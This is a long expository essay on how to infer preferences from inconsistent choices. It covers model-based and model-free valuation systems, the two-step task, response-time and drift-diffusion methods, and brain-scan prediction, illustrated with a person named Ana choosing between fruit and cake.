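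We can also make a theory testable by restricting the mistakes it allows. In *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, Dalton and Ghosal (2011) study people who ignore how their actions will affect their state of mind. In their example, alcohol gives 1 unit of utility and being drunk costs 2. Someone who treats their state of mind as fixed always drinks, because drinking adds 1 whether they are drunk or sober. Their choices are consistent, but they end up with −1 instead of the 0 they would get by not drinking. The theory implies that anyone who picks an option from a long menu is also willing to pick it from any shorter menu that includes it. It therefore can't explain the diner who orders steak only when there are frog's legs on the menu.

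### Which of Ana's selves should count?

We can always explain Ana's choices on the two occasions with two selves, by assuming that a different self was in charge each time. This account would have fit whatever she chose.

We would learn more from choices between menus. Suppose we ask Ana a day ahead to compare a box of fruit, a free choice at the time, and a draw with a 30 percent chance of fruit and a 70 percent chance of cake, matching how often she takes each on the spot. If she prefers the draw to the free choice, resisting cake is probably hard for her. If she prefers the free choice, she may value being able to eat what she feels like on the day. This test assumes she can predict her own behaviour, and the shoppers in Chicago and Los Angeles give us some reason to doubt that.

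But if Ana asks for the box of fruit, she is again choosing in advance. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner time. He knows this, and he shops at three. They point out that buying fish is rational only if his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. They compare him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. Ordering in advance seems sensible for the second man, but that is because we know he can't finish his meals.

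Sadoff and colleagues show that whether exchanges help or harm a customer can depend on which preferences we use. For the typical customer who made exchanges, the exchanges reduced utility by about 5 percent according to preferences estimated from the advance choices, and raised it by about as much according to preferences estimated from the immediate ones. Sadoff and colleagues call economists' usual practice of going by the advance choices "simply tradition". As a tiebreaker, they estimated a third set of preferences from the foods that each customer never exchanged. By that measure, exchanges left half of the customers who made them worse off. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's relation, this method can overrule a choice, because it assumes that what people like about the foods they never exchanged also determines which of the other foods are better for them.

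Even complete data on menus and snacks would sometimes not show whether Ana's preferences change over time. Gul and Pesendorfer note that when temptation is too strong to resist, their model predicts the same behaviour as a model in which preferences change. In their model, Ana has one set of preferences throughout, and she is better off if somebody takes the cake away. If her preferences change, taking the cake away benefits the Ana who planned to eat fruit at the expense of the Ana who would have eaten the cake.

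## Does the brain hold several valuation systems, and should one of them count as the person's preference?

We can explain almost any preference reversal by supposing that the person has another self. Neuroscientists have tried to make such explanations testable by specifying how each valuation system calculates value and looking for evidence of it in experiments, brain scans and the effects of brain damage. They usually describe three systems: Pavlovian, model-free and model-based. If people choose inconsistently because these systems assign conflicting values, perhaps we could recover a person's preference by working out which system represents it and discounting the other two.

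### Three ways to value an action

The Pavlovian system triggers innate reactions, such as approaching food and shrinking from danger. An animal can learn which sights and sounds predict food, but its reaction to them is fixed. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, describes a "looking-glass" experiment in which food moved away from animals that approached it and came closer to those that retreated. The animals couldn't help running towards the food. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour point out that such responses are inflexible but spare the animal from having to learn what to do.

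Young children can make a similar mistake. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a game with two trays of treats, in which children get the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get only the two on the other tray, although they understand the rule.

The model-free system stores a value for each action and updates it after each result. If the stored value is Q and the action has just brought a reward r, the new value is

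Q + α(r − Q)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate and r − Q is the reward prediction error. Suppose a rat presses a lever for cheese worth 10, and α is 0.5. The value of pressing rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and 8.75. To choose, the rat's brain only has to look up this number, but the number contains no information about what the lever produces.

The model-based system calculates the value of pressing the lever by combining the facts that pressing produces cheese and that cheese is currently worth 10. For longer plans, it works through the possible next states and what could follow each, as in the Bellman equation. This is flexible but slow. Two options at each of 20 steps produce more than a million sequences to consider. Dayan argues that having several systems is worthwhile for this reason, even if they sometimes disagree.

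Researchers disagree about whether the brain has three valuation systems. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (Regier and Redish, 2015) counts four because it treats simple reflexes separately. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) suggests that model-based and model-free control are probably two ends of a spectrum.

### Devaluing the outcome

Model-based and model-free systems usually lead to the same action, so experimenters need a situation in which the two systems lead to different actions. The standard method is to make a reward less attractive and see whether the animal keeps working for it. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, she feeds the rat until it is full or makes it associate the food with illness. Finally, she returns the lever but delivers no food, so the rat can't learn by pressing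 it that the food has become worse.

A rat using the model-based system should immediately press less, because it can combine "the lever produces that food" with "I don't want that food". If it uses the model-free system instead, it should keep pressing, because the stored value of pressing is still 8.75.

As Nathaniel Daw, another computational neuroscientist, summarises the results, moderately trained rats respond to the change in the food's value, while overtrained rats keep pressing. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn normally but never form habits. Damage to the inner part, or to some prefrontal areas, makes even rats with little training behave habitually. This is good evidence for two systems in rats, because each kind of behaviour survives damage that removes the other.

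Habit is also a problem for revealed preference. An overtrained rat presses a lever consistently and predictably, but its presses reflect how much it used to value the food.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way to look for both systems in people. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to one screen (say, pink) 70 percent of the time and to another (blue) 30 percent of the time. Symbol B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, whose chances of paying out drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

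Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen and wins. The model-free system raises the value of A because a reward followed it. The model-based system raises the value of the blue screen, which makes B more attractive because B usually leads there.

| After choosing A | Effect of model-free learning | Effect of model-based learning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
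| Usual screen, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unusual screen, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Unusual screen, no win | Less likely | More likely |

Daw and colleagues assumed that each symbol's overall value is a weighted sum of its values in the two systems:

Q(a) = w Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) Q_MF(a)

Here MB and MF stand for model-based and model-free, and w is the weight on the model-based system. The logit rule then turns the overall values into choice probabilities.

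For example, suppose all the values start at 0.5 and the win on the blue screen raises that screen's value to 0.7. The model-based value of A is now 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that of B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. Suppose the win also raises the model-free value of A to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.5. If w is 0.39, the overall values are 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B, so the person will probably repeat A. They will probably switch to B only if w is above 0.71.

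Seventeen adults completed about 200 trials each. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. But this effect also depended on whether they had reached the usual screen, as model-based learning predicts. The median w was 0.39. Only 7 of the 17 individually showed clear signs of both patterns.

Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although neuroscientists had associated the region with model-free prediction errors. The model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that the two systems may exchange information. For example, model-based predictions may help train the model-free system. Other researchers have since disputed the finding.

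Both systems in this model have the same goal of winning money, and they differ only in their estimates of which symbol is more likely to lead to it. The task can therefore provide evidence of two ways of learning, but it can't show that a person has two utility functions.

### Is the mixture real?

If the systems' values simply add up, disagreement between them shouldn't change how much influence each has. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, tested this with four datasets covering 553 people. For each trial, they estimated how much the systems disagreed about the difference in value between the two symbols. In the example above, A is 0.08 worse than B in the model-based system and 0.20 better in the model-free one, so the disagreement is 0.28.

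Lei and Solway found that when the two systems favoured different symbols, the model-based system's influence fell as the disagreement grew in three of the four datasets. They had expected people to rely on it more in these cases. Its influence also fell in all four datasets when the systems favoured the same symbol but disagreed about how much better it was.

Disagreement may not be the cause. In the original version of the task, it correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between the model-free values alone, and models based on either measure gave similar results. But with either measure, the influence of the model-based system varies from trial to trial, so we can't estimate w once and use it to subtract the model-free contribution from all of a person's choices.

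A more basic objection is that the model-free contribution may not exist. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this possibility while using a two-step task to study habits. They report in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that their first participants behaved in a way that neither system could explain, which led them to conclude that these people had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story about a physical journey. A conference poster (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) describes versions with magic carpets or spaceships, which 45 people played. The story explained why the journey sometimes ended in the wrong place, and the odds were the same as in the original task.

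With these instructions, people made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, also simulated purely model-based players who misunderstood the task. Some believed, for example, that one symbol was unlucky. The usual analysis misclassified these players as using a mixture of the two systems. The paper also reports evidence that many real participants misunderstand the task.

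The task can also mislead in the other direction. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) found that fairly small changes to the task can alter what each strategy predicts. These findings weaken the case that we can measure the two systems in a person by fitting w to their choices, but they don't affect the evidence from devaluation and brain damage in rats.

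Researchers still report mixtures of the two systems. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, found an average w of 0.63. In its simulations, the method recovered w reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.82 between true and estimated values. But the simulated players really did combine the two systems, so the simulations don't address the objection that a confused model-based player can also look like a mixture. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that the balance between the systems also depends on the demands of the environment.

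### One value signal or several?

The brain might also contain separate signals for the value of immediate and delayed rewards. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between smaller payments sooner and larger payments later. Some regions, including the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the payments was immediate. Other regions, in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose the later payment. The researchers linked the first set of regions to the extra weight on the present in Laibson's formula and the second to ordinary discounting. On this interpretation, the impulsive and far-sighted selves of economic theory correspond to different parts of the brain.

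In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged the idea that certain brain regions belong to a separate, impulsive valuation system. They offered people a choice between $20 now and a larger sum later, and used each person's choices to estimate what the delayed sum was worth to them. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. If these regions belonged to an impulsive system, their activity should have fallen more steeply with delay than the person's choices implied, but it didn't.

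A single value signal could also explain the 2004 result. People value an immediate payment more than the same payment later, so it should produce more activity in any region that tracks value. But even a single signal wouldn't rule out several valuation systems, because the signal could combine their outputs. Daw and colleagues thought they had found such a combination in the ventral striatum.

Later experiments found signals related to value in many places. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, discuss monkey recordings in which similar signals appeared in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but earlier in the striatum. They doubt that the regions duplicate each other's work, because the signals differ subtly. Some signals may direct attention or movement towards valuable things, and others may belong to separate decision systems.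 They add that nobody knew whether all these signals had to rank the options in the same order.

Recent work supports some division of labour between brain areas. Miranda, Butler and colleagues, in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, recorded individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex and striatum of monkeys. eLife published the study in 2026, and its editors judged the evidence convincing that particular areas play different roles. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain*, a 2025 preprint based on scans of 179 people, reports that model-based and model-free signals vary markedly in how they relate to differences in people's behaviour. Neither result shows whether the regions represent different goals or different ways of reaching the same goals.

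### Does the brain need values to choose?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question an assumption behind the whole dispute by arguing that the brain may often choose without calculating values at all. By "value" they mean a number on a single scale for every kind of good, which would let us compare an orange with an hour's rest. Brain activity that rises with value isn't enough to show that the brain calculates value, because attention, surprise and the vigour of movements can rise with it too.

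In one early experiment, monkey neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, but strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than a fixed value for each reward. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.10 ml.

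Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An algorithm that strengthens successful actions may end up always choosing the third, so its tendencies to choose the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behaviour is optimal, but the tendencies no longer reflect how much juice each action brings. An observer who used revealed preference would conclude that the third action was strictly better than the fourth, although both bring 3 drops.

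People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they later chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the one that lost money. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option and avoid the other within each pair, but not if they had stored the value of each option.

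Hayden and Niv also explain preference reversals differently from Regier and Redish. Regier and Redish describe an experiment in which rats worked harder for a drug than for saccharin but chose saccharin when offered both. The gamblers showed a similar reversal when they put a higher price on one bet but chose the other. Regier and Redish suggest that different decision systems control behaviour in the two situations. Hayden and Niv follow Lichtenstein and Slovic, who came to think that people construct their preferences when asked for them. On that view, people may have no stored values for the two situations to distort.

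Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and economists can still fit a utility function to consistent choices. But their argument undermines the hope of finding such a function ready-made in one part of the brain.

### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

In *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser suggested that people might have a hidden utility function. He ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky called this idea coherent extrapolated volition. It requires an account of what people want now, which their inconsistent choices don't seem to provide.

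Muehlhauser argued that the inconsistency may come from the way three systems combine. If we thought about it, he suggested, we might reject the outputs of the Pavlovian and model-free systems as approximations that take less computation than the model-based system. That would leave the model-based system, which looks more like something with a utility function. He was tentative, and acknowledged that nobody knew whether the model-based system had a coherent utility function or how the three systems interacted.

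He relied on a chapter by Dayan, who assumes for the sake of argument that all three systems share one "Platonic" utility function for outcomes. The systems would still choose differently. The model-free system still assigns a high value to pressing the lever after someone poisons the cheese, and the Pavlovian system drives animals towards food even when it retreats from them. The model-based system "comes closest to being Platonically appropriate", in Dayan's words, because it takes account of what actions lead to and what the results are worth now.

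This is a good reason to trust the model-based system about how to get what we want, but a weaker reason to trust it about what to want. One reply to Muehlhauser pointed out that an algorithm for maximising utility isn't a utility function. Three different algorithms could maximise the same utility function, or three copies of one algorithm could maximise three different ones. If Dayan's supposition is right, the utility function doesn't belong to the model-based system in particular, and that system's choices are just the most up-to-date evidence of it. If the systems have different utility functions, we can't use Dayan's argument to choose between them.

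### What might be lost

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it would make the problem much easier. He imagined somebody adopting the model-based system's utility function and then discovering that love and friendship "were actually in the other two" systems.

Moral psychology offers a possible example. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a large man's body stops it. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him off a footbridge than of opening a trapdoor under him, although the result is the same. Crockett (2013) proposes in *Models of morality* that the model-based system favours saving the five in both cases. But children learn that pushing people leads to tears and punishment, so pushing acquires a negative model-free value. The prospect of screams and blood may also trigger a Pavlovian tendency to hold back.

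If Crockett is right, counting only the model-based system would remove some of our reluctance to hurt people with our own hands. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths might welcome this, but others would feel that they had lost part of their conscience. Crockett's hypothesis fits several findings, but nobody has directly measured the three systems at work in these judgments.

Another reply to Muehlhauser explained how such a loss could happen. Natural selection has acted only on the combined behaviour of the three systems. Suppose an outcome is worth at least 20 units to us on reflection, but the model-based system assigns it only 5 because the other systems have always supplied the remaining 15. If we extract the model-based system alone, we get a value of 5 for that outcome.

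It is also unclear where the model-based system's final goals come from. Calculating the value of an action requires values for its outcomes, which planning alone can't supply. In the usual model of the two-step task, the model-based system calculates how likely each symbol is to lead to each screen, but it shares the values of the options on those screens with the model-free system. Sotala suggests that human values work similarly. In his view, they are concepts that cover situations in which we have been rewarded before, and we come to value those situations for their own sake, partly through the feelings we attach to them. If so, we can't keep the goals while discarding the history of reward that helped form them.

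The other systems may also influence the model-based system. Crockett describes evidence that people stop thinking through a plan when they reach something unpleasant, a Pavlovian reaction within the planning process. This could explain why people object less to diverting the trolley onto a side track where it will kill the large man than to using his body to stop it. On the side track, his death is a side effect, so someone can stop thinking about it and still count the five lives saved. When his body has to stop the trolley, the five are saved later in the same chain of events, so someone who stops thinking at his death never gets to them.

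We wouldn't always reject the faster systems either. Regier and Redish give the example of an experienced fire chief who makes the right decision without deliberating. A shopper who buys the same tuna as last time, instead of comparing brands for half an hour, may also be acting sensibly. Both might endorse their choices after thinking them over.

When a critic in the discussion said that on reflection we would reject most of the outputs of all three systems, Muehlhauser agreed and said his proposal already implied this, since he would accept only an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences. Identifying that system is then only a first step, and most of the work is deciding how to extrapolate from it.

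### Which system chose the cake?

We can't tell from these choices alone which of the three systems led Ana to choose cake. On the logit scale, she favours fruit by 2.20 a day ahead and cake by 0.85 on the spot. One explanation is that the model-based system favours fruit by 2.20 both times and the other systems have no influence in advance. They must then contribute 3.05 in favour of cake on the spot, perhaps because the sight of cake triggers an innate urge to approach it or because she has a habit of buying it at the counter. But the numbers fit equally well if the model-based system produces both choices and its valuation depends on how hungry she is. In that case, it favours cake by 0.85 on the spot and the other systems contribute nothing.

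A devaluation test could give us some evidence. Suppose we tell Ana on several occasions that the baker has used salt instead of sugar. If she still takes the cake as often as before, her usual on-the-spot choices are poor evidence that she wants to eat it. If she stops, we can rule out pure habit.

We still couldn't rule out a Pavlovian urge, because some innate reactions adjust quickly. Sotala describes rats that normally avoid intensely salty food but start to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. Even if further tests convinced us that the model-based system made both of Ana's choices, counting only that system wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it would favour fruit when choosing on Monday for Tuesday, but cake when Tuesday came.

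## What do response times and brain signals add to choices?

Ana takes cake 7 times in 10 when she chooses on the spot, but we can't tell from this whether she badly wants it or barely minds which snack she gets. Measuring how long she takes to choose may help, because people usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Brain scans can also predict some choices before people make them. Both kinds of data can let us make fewer assumptions about noise, but we can't use either to determine which of two conflicting choices to respect.

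### Accumulating evidence

Drift-diffusion models explain how long people take to decide. A person comparing x with y starts with no evidence for either. The evidence then drifts towards one of them at a rate v, the difference in their utilities, while random noise disturbs it. The person chooses x if the evidence reaches a boundary at *a* before one at −*a*, and y if it reaches −*a* first. A cautious person has a higher boundary, so they need more evidence to choose.

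In the simple version used in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), the noise has a variance of 1 per second, and

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = a × (2P(x) − 1) / v

The second formula comes from equating two expressions for the average evidence at the moment of choice. Because the noise averages out to zero, this average is *v* times the average decision time. It is also *a* × P(x) − *a* × (1 − P(x)), because the evidence always ends at either *a* or −*a*. If the options are equally good, *v* is 0 and the average time is *a*².

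The first formula is the logit choice rule with noise scale σ = 1/(2a). In this model, people who set a low boundary make noisier choices because they act on less evidence.

Ben takes tea nine times in ten, and Carl takes it six times in ten. We couldn't tell from their choices alone whether Ben likes tea more than Carl does or just chooses less noisily, but the two explanations imply very different decision times.

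| Explanation | Ben's average time | Carl's average time |
|---|---|---|
| They are equally cautious (*a* = 1), but Ben has a stronger preference | 0.73 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| They have equally strong preferences (v = 0.5), but Ben is more cautious | 3.52 seconds | 0.16 seconds |

If Ben is a little faster than Carl, he probably has the stronger preference. If Ben is more than 20 times slower, he is probably just more careful. We still have to assume that the evidence is equally noisy for both men, because choices and times together reveal only how large v is relative to that noise.

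Plenty of evidence shows that strong preferences lead to quick choices. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) found that response times also help predict whether a person will repeat or reverse a choice. Outside the laboratory, how quickly eBay sellers respond to an offer depends on how much they value it, and journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality.

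People can be slow to choose for reasons other than lacking a clear favourite. In Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, people facing two options took 5.8 seconds on average when they picked one and 7.6 seconds when they picked both. They may have taken longer to pick both because they had no clear favourite, or because it required an extra click.

### Replacing an assumption about noise

The logit rule infers preferences from noisy choices by assuming a particular distribution of random shocks to utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the known result that, without some assumption about the shocks, how often someone chooses each option gives no information about which has the higher utility on average.

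In one of their examples, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, and on each occasion α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. The person takes the gamble when α is above 1, which is 40 percent of the time. A logit model would imply that the person prefers the certain dollar. But the gamble's utility is higher on average, by about 0.05, because it exceeds the dollar's by up to 2.31 when α is above 1 and falls short by at most 0.83 when α is below 1.

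Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can often settle such cases. They assume that a larger utility difference makes a choice faster, and that this relationship is the same whichever option is better. They don't need to know its exact shape. The data then reveal that x is at least as good as y on average if

p(y) F(y, t) ≤ p(x) F(x, t) for every time t

where p(x) is the share of choices that are for x, and F(x, t) is the share of those choices that took no longer than t. In other words, whatever deadline we set, the person must have taken x at least as often as y by then.

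The choices someone makes within one second are those where the utility difference was larger than some amount d, in favour of either x or y. A longer deadline corresponds to a smaller d. If x is ahead at every deadline, then for every d, differences larger than d are at least as common in favour of x as in favour of y. The average difference in favour of x is the first of these frequencies minus the second, added up over all values of d, so it can't be negative.

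In the gamble example, the person makes their fastest choices when the gamble is better by more than 0.83, so the gamble is ahead at short deadlines, but the certain dollar is ahead once we count all the choices. Neither option leads throughout, so the method supports no conclusion and avoids the logit model's mistake. If the logit model is right, the better option leads at every deadline, and an analyst with enough data loses nothing by using the weaker assumptions.

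The method depends on what we mean by "better on average". Suppose we value the gamble by the certain sum that the person would accept in its place. This sum averages only about 88 cents, so the certain dollar now looks better, although the person's choices are the same. The method selects a scale by assuming that equally fast choices of x and y indicate equally large utility differences. This assumption is reasonable if nothing else makes one option quicker to choose, but it would fail if the person had an impulse to grab one of them.

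### How well does it work?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the method on data from an experiment in which 31 people chose repeatedly between 17 snacks. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60 percent of the choices that varied from trial to trial met the condition. For the rest, we would have to collect other evidence or assume something about the noise.

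If we assume that the noise is symmetric, meaning that shocks in favour of x are as likely as equally large shocks in favour of y, we can also use response times to predict choices between options the person has never compared. Suppose someone usually chooses chocolate over nuts and crisps over nuts. We can't infer from transitivity whether they prefer chocolate or crisps. But if they choose chocolate over nuts quickly and crisps over nuts slowly, their preference for chocolate over nuts is probably stronger, so they would probably choose chocolate over crisps.

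Response times vary across trials, so we need a way to compare how quickly a person chooses each snack over nuts. For chocolate, the right measure is the time by which they have chosen it in half of all trials against nuts, including those in which they chose nuts, rather than the average response time. With symmetric noise, this is the response time for the average utility difference. If it is 2 seconds for chocolate and 3 seconds for crisps, both measured against nuts, the method predicts that the person will usually choose chocolate over crisps.

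For the snacks, these predictions were right 81 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for a logit model. When transitivity gave no answer, the predictions were right about 65 percent of the time. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2023) then tried the method on two datasets of choices between gambles. It predicted 76 percent of new choices correctly in one and 72 percent in the other, while the standard models they fitted predicted at most 60 and 59 percent.

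The improvement seems to come from avoiding wrong assumptions. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed that noise has the same distribution for every pair of options, as in the logit model, they could predict exact choice frequencies, but the method no longer did better than standard models.

Some of the remaining errors may not be noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the same two datasets to identify loops that no noisy utility function could explain. Most often, people accepted a series of small reductions in the prize for small increases in the chance of winning, but chose the first gamble over the last when offered both. Tversky's students made loops in the opposite direction. Response times can help us show that a person with such a loop has no single ranking of the gambles, but we can't use them to construct one.

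### Correcting for a default

Benkert and colleagues also use response times to estimate what people would choose without a frame. They reanalysed Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech's experiment on Covid-19 vaccination, in which about 600 people were randomly assigned to one of three versions of a question. One version had "stay unvaccinated" preselected, another had "get vaccinated" preselected, and the third had no default.

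The method assumes that the two defaults influence an indifferent person equally strongly in opposite directions, so this person would accept either one equally quickly. Anyone who accepts the "unvaccinated" default faster than that must prefer to stay unvaccinated, and anyone who accepts the "vaccinated" default faster must prefer the vaccine. We can therefore look for a deadline by which the shares of people who have accepted each default add up to 100 percent. The share who have accepted the "unvaccinated" default by then is the estimate of how many people prefer to stay unvaccinated.

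| | Share who stay unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| "Unvaccinated" selected in advance | 34.2% |
| "Vaccinated" selected in advance | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Estimate from response times | 33.8% |
| Estimate from the midpoint of the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Estimate from Goldin and Reck's simplest assumption | 31.5% |

The response-time estimate is the closest to the result without a default, but probably partly by chance. With about 200 people per version, sampling error could easily move each of the first three figures by 3 percentage points, and the results under the two defaults differ by only 4. When Benkert and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the two groups with defaults, the response-time estimate was the closest of the three in 55 percent of the samples.

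### Teaching AI systems with fewer questions

AI systems often learn what people want by asking them to choose between two options. Easy questions provide little information, because people nearly always give the same answer. For example, most visitors to an online shop skip nearly everything it recommends, so their choices hardly distinguish a product they dislike from one they almost bought. A slow skip suggests that the visitor was close to buying the product.

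*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* turns this into a method by rearranging the formula for decision time. If we score each choice of x as 1 and each choice of y as −1, then

v / a = average score / average decision time

For each question, we calculate the ratio on the right. We then use ordinary linear regression to find the weights on the options' features, such as price and size, that best fit these ratios. We don't need to know *a*, because it rescales all the utilities equally and leaves their order unchanged.

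Recording response times helps more when the questions are easier. If all the questions are equally easy and people pick their favourite 60 percent of the time, the paper's formulas imply that recording times reduces the number of answers we need by only about 3 percent. At 90 percent we need half as many answers, and at 99 percent about one eleventh as many. The number of answers required grows exponentially with the utility difference if we record only choices, and roughly in proportion to it if we also record times.

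In simulations based on three real datasets, the system had a fixed amount of the person's time to find their best option, and it made significantly fewer errors when it used response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same diffusion model to learn reward functions. If we ignore the times, its model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

These gains depend on the diffusion model being right and on people taking a constant amount of time to take in each question. That is plausible for two pictures of snacks but much less so for two long chatbot answers, where a person may be slow simply because there is a lot to read. If a rater quickly picks the more flattering answer, the method will register a strong preference, whether or not the rater would stand by the choice later.

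### Predicting choices from brain activity

Brain signals might reveal people's preferences without requiring them to make choices. In 2011, Ifat Levy, Paul Glimcher and colleagues scanned people as they looked at consumer goods one at a time, without choosing between them. The same people later chose between the goods outside the scanner. Activity during the scans in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, two regions that earlier studies had linked to value, predicted these choices better than chance.

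*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel, 2014) builds models that relate people's choices to their brain responses when they aren't deciding anything, then uses the models to predict choices between new items and by new groups of people. Such predictions could be useful when there are no choices to observe, such as before a product goes on sale. They might also help with Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, which requires knowing what a person would choose from menus they have never faced.

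Such predictions are still far too inaccurate to replace choices. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, scanned people's brains as they chose between foods in different packages. Patterns of brain activity predicted the choices with up to 61.2 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the most predictive regions processes visual information, so the predictions may rely partly on how eye-catching a package is rather than how much the person wants the food.

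In 2019 Vered Kurtz-David and colleagues looked for the source of inconsistency in the brain. They scanned people who were dividing budgets between two risky accounts, a task much like the one Choi and colleagues gave Dutch adults. The amount each choice contributed to a person's violations of GARP was correlated with activity in regions that also track value, including part of the medial prefrontal cortex. One interpretation is that inconsistency arises while the brain is working out values, and not only when the person carries out a choice. However, people are more likely to contradict themselves when two options are close in value, and such choices may also require more activity in these regions.

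### The case for mindless economics

Gul and Pesendorfer argued in a 2008 essay, *The Case for Mindless Economics*, that brain data are irrelevant to economic theory. In their view, an economic model describes only what people choose. Saying that someone maximises utility isn't a claim about what happens in their brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute the model. Their own model of temptation uses only choices between menus. They also rejected the use of brain data by economists to judge that people would be happier with something they didn't choose.

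Colin Camerer, one of the economists behind the brain-scan predictions, replied that several theories often fit the same choices, and that knowing how people decide can help us choose between them. Those theories may make different predictions about choices nobody has observed yet. Gul and Pesendorfer's own model is an example. A person may dislike having cake on the menu because it is hard to resist or because they sometimes give in, and Toussaert needed more than menu rankings to tell which. If resisting takes effort, response times or brain activity might reveal that effort.

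The response-time results support Camerer on the narrower question of prediction. They meet Gul and Pesendorfer's own standard, which is whether response times improve predictions of choices. For gambles, they improved predictions by more than ten percentage points. Gul and Pesendorfer could accept this without changing their view of economic theory, since a forecaster can use any variable that works. The results also don't answer their objection to overruling people's choices.

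### What could we learn from Ana's response times and brain scans?

We could treat choosing a day ahead and choosing on the spot as two frames, and apply Benkert and colleagues' method to Ana. Suppose that when she chooses ahead, she takes fruit within 3 seconds 60 percent of the time, and when she chooses on the spot, she takes cake within 3 seconds 40 percent of the time. These shares add up to 100 percent, so we would estimate that she really prefers fruit 60 percent of the time. But this assumes that choosing ahead pushes her towards fruit exactly as strongly as choosing on the spot pushes her towards cake. Someone who thinks only the on-the-spot choices are distorted would reject that assumption, and Ana's response times couldn't show who was right.

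Suppose that on the spot she takes about half a second when she chooses cake and two seconds when she chooses fruit. Under Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' assumptions, the fast choices show that when she wants cake, she wants it strongly. The simple diffusion model predicts the same average time for both snacks, so it can't explain the difference unless we let the evidence start closer to the boundary for cake, perhaps because of a habit or a Pavlovian urge. Her speed would then reflect a bias that we might want to remove, rather than how strongly she wants cake.

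A brain scan wouldn't resolve the conflict either. Suppose we scan Ana before each of her 20 choices and train a program to predict them from the scans. We judge the program by how many it gets right, counting the 8 choices of cake as well as the 12 of fruit. If her brain activity differs between the two situations, a good program will usually predict fruit when she chooses ahead and cake when she chooses on the spot, so the conflict will remain. If her brain activity is always the same, the program can do no better than predict whichever snack is more common in the training data, which again depends on when we observed her.

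Relying on a "value region" instead of a trained program doesn't avoid this problem, because researchers identify these regions largely by finding activity that matches people's choices. If the activity indicated that Ana valued fruit more than cake, but she reached for cake, she may have made a mistake, or the region may not fully capture what she values. To conclude that she made a mistake, we would need a reason to trust the signal other than its record of predicting her choices.

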